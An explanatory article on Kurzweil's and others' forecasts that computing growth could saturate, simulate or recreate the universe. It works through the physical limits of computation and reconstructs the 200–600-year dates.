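# Simulating the universe as the endpoint of exponential growth in computing

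## Three claims: filling, simulating and recreating the universe

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that human life changes beyond prediction. Most forecasts about it stop within this century, but some authors extrapolate the growth of computing power since about 1900 to a time, between two hundred and six hundred years from now, when computation operates on the scale of the whole universe. The best known of them is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition systems who has published forecasts of machine intelligence since the 1980s.

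Writers on universe-scale computing make three different claims. The first, which Kurzweil calls saturation, is that intelligence will spread outward and turn the matter of the universe into computers. The second, simulation, is that a computer could follow what happens in the universe step by step. The third, recreation, is that an advanced civilisation could bring back the past, including dead people, or make a new universe. The claims depend on different assumptions, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

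### Growth, operations and bits

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If its doubling time is T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gives the example of lily pads spreading on a lake. The owner sees no danger while they cover less than one percent of the water and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings increase their area by a factor of 128, and they cover the lake.

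A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference to growth over long periods. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time of information technologies at about one year, which gives roughly thousandfold growth in a decade. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts it at about sixteen months for the computing power that a dollar buys, which gives about 180-fold growth in a decade.

Moore's law, the most familiar case of such growth, is the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil counts shrinking transistors on integrated circuits as the fifth technology to drive the growth of computing, and he expects a sixth, circuits built in three dimensions. He cites the vacuum tube as a precedent, since engineers shrank it until they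 could no longer keep the vacuum, and by then radios already used transistors. On this account, the growth would continue after Moore's law ended. This is Kurzweil's own interpretation, and much of what follows depends on it.

Moore's law is about transistors per chip, and Kurzweil's graphs show calculations per second per dollar. Filling a universe depends on the total amount of computation, and so also on how much matter people build into computers. Kurzweil himself makes this distinction in the 2002 talk, where he says computing grows inward when it uses finer grains of matter and outward when it uses more of the universe's matter. Most growth so far has been inward, but the cosmic forecasts depend on outward growth.

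The size of a computer can be described by the number of bits it holds and the number of operations it performs each second. A bit is one choice between two states, and an operation (or op) is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit. Kurzweil counts in "calculations per second", or cps. A machine with m parts, each of which can take two positions, has 2^m possible states and a capacity of m bits. Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who had built some of the first programmable computers, gives this rule in *Calculating Space* (1969). He cautions that a machine with every register at zero has exactly the same capacity as one that holds the solution of a difficult equation, so the number of bits doesn't show whether the machine is doing anything useful.

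To simulate a physical system, a programmer describes its state, writes a rule that turns each state into the next, and has the computer apply the rule repeatedly. An exact simulation follows every degree of freedom, meaning every independent way the system can vary, such as the position of one particle along one axis. A partial simulation, such as a weather forecast or a computer crash test, leaves out detail, regions or periods and approximates the rest.

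A digital machine can simulate a system exactly only if the system has a finite number of states. Zuse observed that no finite machine can reproduce even the rule that (a × b) / a = b for every pair of numbers, because it eventually runs out of digits. If a particle could be at any of infinitely many points along a line, no digital computer could record its position in full. Quantum mechanics eases this problem because, according to Norman Margolus in *Crystalline Computation*, it makes both the amount of information in a physical system and the rate at which that information changes finite.

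### What each claim asserts

In Kurzweil's 2005 book, saturation means using matter and energy for computation "to an optimal degree", as far as physics allows. He expects this to happen first in the solar system. Intelligence would then expand outward, quickly reaching the maximum speed at which information can travel. Kurzweil describes how matter would end up being used but leaves open what it would compute. Saturation need not involve all matter. He remarks that a civilisation could use one ten-thousandth of the universe's mass and energy, leave the rest as it was, and still have so much computing power that it would be hard to compare with anything today.

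Matter in its saturated form is called computronium. Margolus and his colleague Tommaso Toffoli, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brought the word into use in the early 1990s. Margolus pictures large crystals of identical, molecule-sized computing elements that a programmer could set to imitate physical systems. A small chunk would outdo all the computers of the late 1990s put together, and one use he gives for it is modelling the flow of fluids. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil uses the word for matter organised to compute as densely as possible, without requiring that it simulate anything. This shift in meaning from simulation to filling makes it harder for readers to keep the two claims apart.

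The physicist Seth Lloyd, also of MIT, supplied the standard numbers for simulating the universe by estimating how many bits it can hold and how many operations it can have performed since it began. These totals can be read as the computing needed to copy the universe's history step by step, or as the most that the universe's own matter could compute. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil reads them the second way, as a level for the growth of computing to reach. But reaching that level would show only that a civilisation commanded a universe's worth of computing. It would still need a computer on which to run the copy, and the universe's matter is already in use.

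Recreating the universe can mean computing its past or producing a new physical universe. Frank Tipler, a physicist, has argued that life in the far future could resurrect everyone who has ever lived by computing them again. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested in the 1990s that machine intelligences with overwhelming processing power should be able to reconstruct human society by tracing atomic events backward in time. *Are We Living in a Simulation?*, a post on kottke.org, recounts the idea. James Gardner, a complexity theorist, conjectures that intelligent life produces offspring universes and sets their physical laws.

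### A box of gas

A sealed one-litre box of air illustrates how the claims differ. At room temperature it holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. For simplicity, an exact simulation could treat them as smooth balls that obey Newton's laws. Each ball needs six numbers, three for its position and three for its velocity. At 64 bits per number, the state of the box takes about 10²⁵ bits. The molecules collide roughly 10³² times a second, so simulating the air in real time takes at least that many operations per second, and in practice many more.

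A partial simulation can take almost no computation. An engineer who only wants the pressure of a gas can calculate it in one line of arithmetic from the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. Lattice gases, which Margolus and his colleagues ran on purpose-built machines, fall between this and a full simulation. A set of bits at each point of a grid records which particles are there and which way they are heading. At every step the machine moves the particles along the grid, then uses a table to look up what happens to those that have landed on the same point. Real molecules don't behave this way, but at a large enough scale the pattern flows like a fluid. Margolus reports that lattice gases turned out to be less suited than people had hoped to the fast flows in which turbulence appears.

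In all these cases the computer is outside the box and the air inside remains air, so the engineer has simulated the box without saturating it. She could also do the reverse by taking the atoms apart and rebuilding them as the densest processor that physics allows. That would saturate the box, but if the processor only ran a chess program, the box would contain neither the air nor a model of it.

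Even a perfect model would not recover yesterday's arrangement of the molecules in the box. A simulation can start from any arrangement, and nearly all arrangements with the same energy give the same pressure and temperature. To find the one that actually occurred, the engineer would need complete details of today's arrangement and of the heat and light that have since leaked out through the walls, which a faster computer could not supply. To make a second, real box of air, she would need a pump rather than a computer.

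The three claims are not entirely separate. Recreating past people by computation involves a simulation, since the people would exist as part of a running model, but the simulation could be partial. It might cover one planet over some thousands of years, for example, and only approximate the rest of the sky. Saturation, if it happened, would supply operations that the other projects could use. It could just as easily undermine them, because a universe rebuilt as processors would no longer be the universe that anyone set out to simulate.

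### The sixth epoch

Kurzweil's version of saturation comes at the end of a six-epoch history of the universe. He argues that evolution uses the information-processing methods of each epoch to create the next, as when DNA built brains and brains built technology.

| Epoch | Kurzweil's title (2005) | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics and Chemistry | Atomic structures |
| 2 | Biology | DNA |
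| 3 | Brains | Neural patterns |
| 4 | Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
| 5 | Merger of Technology and Human Intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| 6 | The Universe Wakes Up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

In Kurzweil's scheme, the singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads from Earth in the sixth. In his 2024 book, he writes that humanity is still in the fourth. He expects the fifth to begin when a machine passes a strict Turing test, meaning that nobody can tell it from a human in a text conversation. Since 1999 he has predicted that this will happen in 2029, and he expects the singularity around 2045.

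The first four rows of the table are history and the last two are forecasts. Kurzweil justifies putting them in one series with graphs of milestones, from the first living things to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between milestones keep shrinking. To answer the suspicion that he had picked milestones to suit the curve, he plotted fifteen different lists of key events and found much the same trend. Even if the trend is real, it ends at the present day and covers events on only one planet. The spacing of past milestones has no bearing on whether matter in distant galaxies can become part of a computer, which is a question about physics.

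Kurzweil's passages differ on how far the sixth epoch goes beyond saturation. In the 2005 book he writes that a civilisation which has saturated its surroundings will learn to control gravity and the other cosmological forces and will "engineer the universe it wants", which he calls the goal of the singularity. In context, this means moving real matter about in the existing universe, although the phrase alone sounds like recreation. He discusses making new universes separately and more warily. Doing so would give a civilisation more room to expand, but he notes that no theory of multiple universes allows communication between them beyond passing on basic laws and constants.

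In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil briefly discusses processes whose outcome can be predicted only by running them. If the process is the whole universe, he says, "presumably you can't simulate it unless you step outside the universe". Zuse had made a similar remark in 1969, that a closed region of space cannot hold the information about its own state. Both men say this in passing and neither offers a proof. Later in the same talk, Kurzweil forecasts that intelligence will saturate the universe. This is consistent with his earlier remark, because he expects computation to fill the universe but does not expect it to include a complete model of the universe.

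The 2024 book describes the sixth epoch in one sentence, as intelligence spreading through the universe and "turning ordinary matter into computronium". This is the plainest statement of saturation in the three works, and it does not mention a simulated universe or a new one.

### Where the ideas came from

The ideas behind these claims are older than Kurzweil's books and came from people with different interests. The statistician I. J. Good contributed the idea of runaway growth in intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument concerns what happens to human designers and does not depend on intelligence spreading to the stars.

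Zuse asked whether the cosmos might be a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its neighbours. Using an estimate of 10⁴¹ elementary lengths for the size of the universe, he calculated that it contains about 10¹²³ elementary cubes. If each cube held a single bit, the number of possible states would be 2 raised to the power 10¹²³, which he thought was still far too low. He acknowledged that a grid almost inevitably singles out one state of motion as special, which relativity does not allow, and he offered his ideas as a stimulus to physicists, not as a finished theory. He was describing how nature might already work, and did not propose that people build a second universe or convert this one into a computer.

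Moravec and Tipler connected machines and cosmology in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence, and his later essays considered what such minds might do with simulated worlds. He wrote in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) that descendants who can change their own representations at will may find ways to venture far from what people now regard as reality. Tipler started instead with the fate of the universe and asked what physics would have to be like for life to compute forever.

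In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil conjectured that intelligence would prove more powerful than the impersonal forces of cosmology and would decide how the universe ends. By 2002 he had Lloyd's estimate, and he used the growth rate of computing to calculate how many decades it would take to reach that figure.

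## How much computation matter allows

In his 2002 calculation, Kurzweil took the level that computing would grow towards from Lloyd, who had asked how powerful a computer could be if only the laws of physics limited it. Answering this requires no knowledge of future machines, because any computer is a physical object. Its energy limits its speed, its entropy and size limit its memory, and its temperature determines the minimum energy needed to erase what it has stored.

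### Energy and speed

A bit flips when the system that holds it passes into a new state that a measurement can tell apart from the old one with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. In 1998 Margolus and the information theorist Lev Levitin published a proof that a system with average energy E, measured from the lowest energy it can have, takes at least a time of πħ/2E to reach an orthogonal state. The symbol ħ stands for Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If each such change counts as one operation, then

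operations per second ≤ 2E/πħ

and one joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations per second. This is the Margolus–Levitin bound. The computer need not use the joule up. It must have the energy available while it works, and in principle it can return the energy to a battery afterwards.

*Spacetime foam* (Ng 2008) gives a short proof. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies Eₙ, in shares pₙ that add up to one. The overlap between the initial state and the state at time t is the sum of pₙ·exp(−iEₙt/ħ), and the two states are orthogonal when this sum is zero. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). When we set x = Eₙt/ħ and average over all the energies, the cosines give the real part of the overlap and the sines give the imaginary part, apart from a sign. Both parts are zero when the states are orthogonal, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t is at least πħ/2E.

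In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the theorem to whole computers by adding up the speeds of their logic gates, the devices that carry out elementary operations. If a fixed amount of energy is split among N gates, each gate runs N times more slowly, so the total number of operations per second stays the same. Lloyd also pointed out that small quantum computers already ran at the limit. In one kind, the nucleus of an atom acts as a magnet that points up for 0 and down for 1, and a magnetic field flips it in the minimum time for the energy of that interaction. These machines are still slow because the interaction is very weak and almost all their energy is locked in the mass of their atoms.

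*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) contrasts quantum computers, which reach the bound, with ordinary electronics, where each gate moves millions of electrons and falls far short of it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can meet the bound exactly. The conditions are narrow, and a system in which random noise gives every possible state some probability can never meet them. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) extends the theorem from quantum states to measurable quantities, whose average values also cannot change faster than the mean energy allows.

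### Entropy, size and memory

Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, given its energy, volume and other overall properties. If there are W of them, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A system with W states can hold log₂ W bits, so

bits = S/(k ln 2).

The entropy in this formula is the maximum the system could have. A computer in the middle of a calculation is in one definite state, so its actual entropy is zero. The maximum entropy measures how many states the computer could have been in, which determines how much memory it has.

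Jacob Bekenstein, who developed the theory of black-hole entropy, found a limit that, unlike the formula, can be used without knowing what the system is made of. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. The limit is finite because quantum uncertainty makes very similar states indistinguishable, so a bounded region with bounded energy has a finite number of distinct states. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Anders Sandberg (1999) calculates that the limit is about four million bits for a hydrogen atom and 44 for a proton.

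The bound is usually very loose, and only black holes are known to reach it. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, it gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, whereas Lloyd's method of counting states gives about 10³¹.

The Bekenstein bound rises with energy, but packing ever more energy into the same space eventually creates a black hole, which limits how much memory the space can hold. The holographic principle, a conjecture from research on quantum gravity, sets this limit by the region's surface area, at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre, whatever is inside. A one-litre sphere could hold about 5 × 10⁶⁷ bits, but only if it were a black hole with seven times the mass of the Earth. Because the limit depends on surface area, doubling a region's radius only quadruples its maximum memory, even though its volume grows eightfold.

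### The price of erasing a bit

John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, corrected this in 1961 by showing that only the loss of information has an unavoidable cost. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. It loses nothing, because anyone who knows the output can work out the input. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whatever it was before. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the old value has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random jostling of molecules it appears as heat. At temperature T the least possible amount is

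kT ln 2 per erased bit,

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a hundred times less at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space. Igor Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a review by a researcher in chip design, notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Ordinary computers use far more energy per switch than the Landauer limit. A 100-watt chip with a billion gates, all switching a billion times a second, would spend about 10⁻¹⁶ joules on each switch, some 35,000 times the minimum.

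A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this energy loss altogether. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps. One reversible gate takes three inputs, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying the gate a second time restores the original values, and with suitable inputs it can perform AND, NOT and copying, from which engineers can build any other operation. A reversible computation needs extra memory for intermediate results. According to Sandberg, its running time grows only in proportion to that of the original computation, and its memory requirement grows slightly faster than the original's.

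Two kinds of erasure remain. Error correction turns many faulty states into one correct state, which is irreversible, and a machine that observes the outside world takes in information that it can't always remove reversibly. Designers can make errors rarer by raising the energy barrier between 0 and 1, since the chance of heat flipping a bit falls as exp(−B/kT), where B is the height of the barrier. On this account, a large reversible computer would still need power, but perhaps not much.

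Reversible computing had achieved only modest practical results when Markov reviewed it. Superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin had computed with less heat than Landauer's figure for erasing a bit, but apparently did not scale to large sizes. In conventional chips, wires and the amplifiers along them used between 30 and 60 percent of the energy, which reversible logic does not reduce.

### The ultimate laptop

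Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer that he called the "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all this energy were used for logic, the Margolus–Levitin bound would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

To calculate the maximum memory, Lloyd looks for the arrangement of that energy, in that volume, with the most possible states. Solid matter has relatively few because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its protons and neutrons, where it adds almost nothing to the number of states. Turning the mass into radiation spreads the energy over an enormous number of light waves. Lloyd therefore treats the litre as a box of light in thermal equilibrium. The standard formula for such radiation gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. Its entropy, 4E/3T, is equivalent to 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, and each bit could flip more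 than 10¹⁹ times a second.

So the laptop would be a fireball, which Lloyd compares to "a little piece of the Big Bang". Its radiation would press on the walls with about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, roughly two hundred million times the pressure at which Sandberg estimates the bonds in diamond break. Nobody knows how to control matter in this condition, and correcting its errors would be harder still. Lloyd calculated that the laptop could radiate erroneous bits away through its surface fast enough only if fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even then, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the total output of the Sun. He took this as a reason to run such a computer below its maximum speed.

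Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter are a more useful target. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each held one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic at 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, the total would be about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This is more than ten billion times slower than the fireball, but it would not require an explosion. But even a machine with only 10²³ bits would need thousands of years to read its memory once if it read the bits one after another at a trillion per second.

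Lloyd also considered squeezing the kilogram into a black hole about 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius. It would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it would hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and would evaporate after some 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Knowing whether anyone could feed a problem into it and read out the answer would require a theory of quantum gravity, which doesn't yet exist. Gambini, Porto and Pullin, in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argue that gravity sets tighter limits than Lloyd's, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computers and a billion for serial ones. The fastest one-kilogram computer would then perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second.

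### Totals for the observable universe

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd extended the calculation to everything within the cosmic horizon, the distance from which light has had time to reach us. The number of operations follows from the age and density of the universe. In a talk that year, *The Computational Universe*, Lloyd took an age of thirteen billion years and a density of about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre. With those values, the calculation goes as follows.

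| Quantity | How to get it | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Age, t | 13 billion years in seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ s |
| Volume | (ct)³ | 2 × 10⁷⁸ m³ |
| Mass | Volume × 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ kg/m³ | 3 × 10⁵¹ kg |
| Energy, E | Mass × c² | 3 × 10⁶⁸ J |
| Operations per second | E/ħ | 3 × 10¹⁰² |
| Operations so far | Operations per second × t | 10¹²⁰ |

The last line is a total for the whole of cosmic history, so it can't be compared directly with a figure in calculations per second.

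Lloyd also derived the total from the density of the universe. Observations suggest that this is close to the critical density, at which expansion and gravity are in balance. The critical density is roughly 1/Gt², where G is the gravitational constant and t is the age of the universe. Substituting it reduces the total to (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which quantum effects and gravity become equally important. The universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times old, so the total is about 6 × 10¹²¹.

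To find the number of bits, Lloyd again imagined all the matter converted into radiation. The energy of radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature and the entropy with the third, so the number of bits is the number of operations to the power ¾, or 10⁹⁰. Matter in the universe is spread much more thinly than in the laptop, so the radiation would have a temperature of only about 20 kelvin, with a trillion bits in each cubic metre.

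If gravity can store information too, the holographic principle raises the memory estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits, which is 10³⁰ times the estimate without gravity. This figure is the area of the horizon divided by the square of the Planck length (the distance light travels in one Planck time), which again comes to (t/t_P)². The lower estimate uses well-tested physics, but theCHigher one depends on a conjecture, and Lloyd doesn't explain how anyone would write to gravitational memory or read from it.

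These totals are deliberately rough. Lloyd ignores factors like 2π and treats the horizon as a cube with sides ct long. Cosmologists put the edge of the observable universe about 46 billion light-years away, because space expanded while the light was travelling, and a sphere of that radius has more than a hundred times the cube's volume. In the 2002 talk, Lloyd says that the number of operations may be nearer 10¹²² and that a factor of a hundred is acceptable in astrophysics. Other simplifications have smaller effects. Radiation dominated the energy of the universe for roughly its first 50,000 years, but including that period at most doubles the operations performed in it, and counting the energy of gravity doubles the total.

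Lloyd expected the computing power available to humanity to stay far below all these totals.

### Solar systems and planets as computers

Kurzweil expects saturation to begin with the solar system, whose capacity he puts at roughly 10⁷⁰ to 10⁸⁰ calculations per second. By Lloyd's figures per kilogram, the solar system's mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms could perform 2 × 10⁷⁰ operations per second at the rate for ordinary matter and about 10⁸¹ at the rate for the fireball. Kurzweil's range is therefore consistent with the physical limits, but more than 99 percent of that mass is the Sun. Sandberg puts the rest, excluding hydrogen and helium, at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms. A civilisation that built only with this material would get about 10⁶⁶ operations per second at the rate for ordinary matter. To reach the top of Kurzweil's range, it would have to turn the Sun and planets into radiation and keep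 the result under control.

Sandberg, a Swedish researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, sketched three computers on this scale, taking into account that their builders would also have to hold them up, cool them and connect their parts.

| Design | Form | Memory in bits | Bits it can erase per second | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Diamond-like sphere, 9,000 km in radius | 10⁴⁷ | 2.6 × 10³² | Supply of carbon, strength of diamond, cooling |
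| Uranos | Swarm of objects around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance | 10⁵² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | Supply of matter, output of the star |
| Chronos | Spinning ball of nuclear matter, about 100 km in radius | 5 × 10⁶¹ | 7 × 10⁵³ | Mass of a star cluster, strength of nuclear bonds |

Zeus has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth and is nearly as large as a solid diamond ball can be. Sandberg estimates that above a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, the pressure at the centre would crush the crystal. Most of Zeus would be wiring, because each processing node is connected to about a hundred others and one link in a hundred runs a long way. The connections take up some 2,200 times as much room as the nodes, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface. Sandberg credits Zeus with up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, but this assumes 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, and the layer has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes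 of the size he specifies, 0.3 millimetres across. At one operation per picosecond each, those nodes would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He adds that a node would more likely be a cluster of many processors, which could raise the total by a factor of up to 10¹².

Signals would take a long time to cross such a machine relative to the length of its computing steps. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a post on Sandberg's blog, gives the average delay between two random points in a sphere of radius R as 36R/35c. For Zeus this is about 0.03 seconds, or thirty billion of its picosecond steps. In a human brain, the longest delays are about a tenth of a second, in which a fast neuron can fire ten times. Zeus would therefore have to work as a vast number of nearly independent parts, and any process involving the whole machine would be very slow compared with processes inside each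 part.

Zeus runs at 4 kelvin to reduce the energy needed to erase a bit, but at that temperature it can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations. Almost all its operations must therefore be reversible. Uranos runs on sunlight and can erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits per second. Even so, if its material ran at the full rate that Lloyd's limits allow for ordinary matter, 10⁶⁶ operations per second, it could erase only one bit in every 10²⁰ operations. Kurzweil's solar-system figures are credible only for a machine that is reversible and free of errors to an extent that nobody has approached.

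Chronos is the most doubtful of the three. Its core contains 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, and a body of that mass would normally become a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to prevent the collapse at 100 kilometres. He concedes that Chronos would need extreme amounts of energy and that its performance might not justify building it.

### Computing with very little energy

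All the speeds above assume that one operation requires one change to an orthogonal state. Stephen Jordan, a physicist then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) that this assumption can fail. He described a machine that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three orthogonal states. Sandberg's paper cites a warning from Landauer that anyone can write down a relation between energy and time and call it a fundamental limit, and that the trouble begins when people publish them.

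Jordan's design adapts an idea of Richard Feynman's. A row of quantum bits serves as a clock, with one position for each gate in the computation. Each time interactions between neighbouring bits move the clock forward one position, they also apply the corresponding gate. Because the clock is a quantum object, it can be in many positions at once. Jordan starts it as a wave spread over about as many positions as the computation has gates. He adds idle steps at both ends of the computation, so that the wave starts before the first gate and nearly all of it ends up past the last one.

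A broad, smooth wave has very little energy. As it travels along the row, it overlaps so much with where it was a moment before that it reaches only one or two clearly different states during the whole computation. In that time the machine applies every gate, whether there are a thousand or a billion. The exact time at which each gate acts is uncertain, but the gates act in the right order because the uncertainties in their timing are all linked. The ratio of operations per second to energy grows in proportion to the number of gates and has no upper limit.

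The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, since it concerns orthogonal states. Lloyd's inference from states to operations does not hold in general, so 10¹²⁰ is a strict ceiling on computation only with further assumptions about physics. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, agrees with Jordan that energy alone does not determine a computer's speed. The 2025 work on black-hole computers still gives 2Et/πħ as the limit on operations, but the machines it describes apply gates by switching interactions on and off, whereas the interactions in Jordan's design never change.

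Jordan's result weakens the proof that 10¹²⁰ is a maximum, but it gives no practical way to exceed that number. If the interactions have a fixed strength, his design saves energy without making the computer any faster. Making it faster without limit would require interactions that grow stronger as the computation gets longer. Jordan also leaves open whether a machine with so little energy could withstand noise. He thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, and suggests that a limit would return if signals have a maximum speed and bits a maximum density. For ordinary matter, this limit can be estimated from the time light takes to travel between atoms. Light crosses a gap of 0.2 nanometres in about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, so the 10²⁵ atoms in a kilogram could perform no more than about 10⁴³ two-bit operations per second. That is a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, but still far below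 the figure for the fireball.

### What stops engineers first

Markov accepts limits like Lloyd's but objects that they are too loose to affect any real computer. Engineers run into heat, wiring and manufacturing costs long before they come near the limit set by E = mc².

Heat was already limiting chip speeds by 2004, when Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, and chip makers began to add more processors to each chip instead of raising its speed. Wires are the other bottleneck. They have become slower relative to gates with each generation of chips, and by 2014 between 50 and 80 percent of the gates in a high-performance chip only boosted signals along wires. Even light travels only six centimetres in one cycle of a 5-gigahertz clock.

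Markov regards a result published by David Fisher in 1988 as one of the few reasonably tight limits. Suppose a computation takes T steps on a single processor. Spreading it over an unlimited number of processors can't reduce the time below roughly T^(1/3) steps if they lie on a flat surface, or T^(1/4) if they fill a volume, because signals need time to travel between them. For a computation of a trillion steps, the minimum is about 10,000 on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block. Kurzweil expects three-dimensional circuits to sustain growth after flat chips reach their limits, but Markov calls the gain for a single large problem significant rather than dramatic. A solid block is also harder to cool, since doubling its width gives it eight times as many circuits but only four times the surface area for releasing heat.

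## How the dates of 200, 300 and 600 years are calculated

Every date for universe-scale computing comes from the same short calculation. It takes a starting level of computing, B, and a ceiling, C, and divides the gap between them into doublings of T years each. If growth continues at a steady rate, it reaches the ceiling after

T × log₂(C/B) years.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. Errors in the ceiling or the starting level therefore make little difference to the date. A ceiling a thousand times too high adds only about ten doublings to a total of nearly three hundred. The doubling time matters far more, since halving it halves the number of years.

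### The dates side by side

In his paper on the ultimate laptop, Lloyd calculated that ordinary computers would match its speed in 250 years if Moore's law continued. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would last that long. In his 2002 talk, he said that Moore's law "has to end in about 600 years", because by then computers would be using all the matter and energy in the universe. That figure is an upper limit on how long the trend could last.

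*Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, also arrives at 600 years, but from the future of the universe instead of its past. Krauss and Starkman calculated that accelerating expansion limits any one observer to processing about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, however long a civilisation lasts. They concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years.

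Unlike the physicists' dates, Kurzweil's are forecasts. His dates for the whole universe depend on finding a way around the speed of light, such as wormholes, which are hypothetical shortcuts through space.

| Author | What growth would reach | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd (2000) | Speed of the ultimate laptop | 250 years |
| Lloyd (2002) | Capacity of all matter and energy in the universe | About 600 years |
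| Krauss and Starkman (2004) | The most that any observer can ever compute | At most 600 years |
| Kurzweil (2002) | Near saturation of the solar system | Within 200 years |
| Kurzweil (2002) | Saturation of the universe, if light speed is no barrier | Within 300 years |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Limits of the solar system | Early in the 22nd century |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Saturation of the universe, if light speed is no barrier | Well before the end of the 22nd century |
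| Kurzweil (2005) | Saturation of the universe, if light speed is a barrier | Billions of years |

### Reconstructing 250 and 600 years

The physicists give their dates without the full working, so the sums here are reconstructions.

Lloyd does give the size of the gap for the 250 years. A computer in 2000 performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second, and the ultimate laptop would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰, some forty powers of ten more. Elsewhere in the paper, he notes that the density of bits in computers had risen by a factor of 10⁸ in fifty years. Five more such periods would give forty powers of ten in exactly 250 years. The doubling time is then about 23 months, close to the two years he gives for Moore's law.

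The 600-year calculation probably starts from Lloyd's deliberate overestimate, in his paper on the universe, of the work done by all the world's computers. He assumed a billion machines, each running at a billion clock cycles per second and performing 100,000 logical operations per cycle. Together they would perform 10²³ operations per second, or about 10³¹ over two years. If computing power doubles every two years, that is also about half of all the operations that computers had ever performed.

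Growing from 10³¹ operations to the 10¹²⁰ of cosmic history takes 89 powers of ten, or about 296 doublings. The number of years depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Years for 296 doublings | Who uses this doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 591 | Lloyd; upper figure of Krauss and Starkman |
| 18 months | 443 | Lower figure of Krauss and Starkman |
| 16 months | 394 | Kurzweil's 2024 book, for computing per dollar |
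| 1 year | 296 | Kurzweil in 2002 |

The estimates of 600 and 300 years differ mainly in the doubling time used to calculate them. Neither author had better information than the other about how much the universe can compute.

If Lloyd reached 600 years this way, his calculation mistakenly compares two years of human computing with thirteen billion years of cosmic computing. Growth would stop sooner, when computers matched the rate at which the universe's matter can compute, about 3 × 10¹⁰² operations per second. Reaching that rate from 10²³ operations per second takes 264 doublings, or 528 years at two years each. Lloyd joked in the talk that the whole universe would by then be running "Windows 2540", which fits 528 years better than 600.

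The flaw doesn't affect Krauss and Starkman, because their limit is on the total number of bits processed. In their calculation, an observer can collect only a finite amount of energy, and processing each bit uses some of it. Under steady doubling, the running total is always about twice the amount from the latest doubling period, so it reaches their limit after about 590 years.

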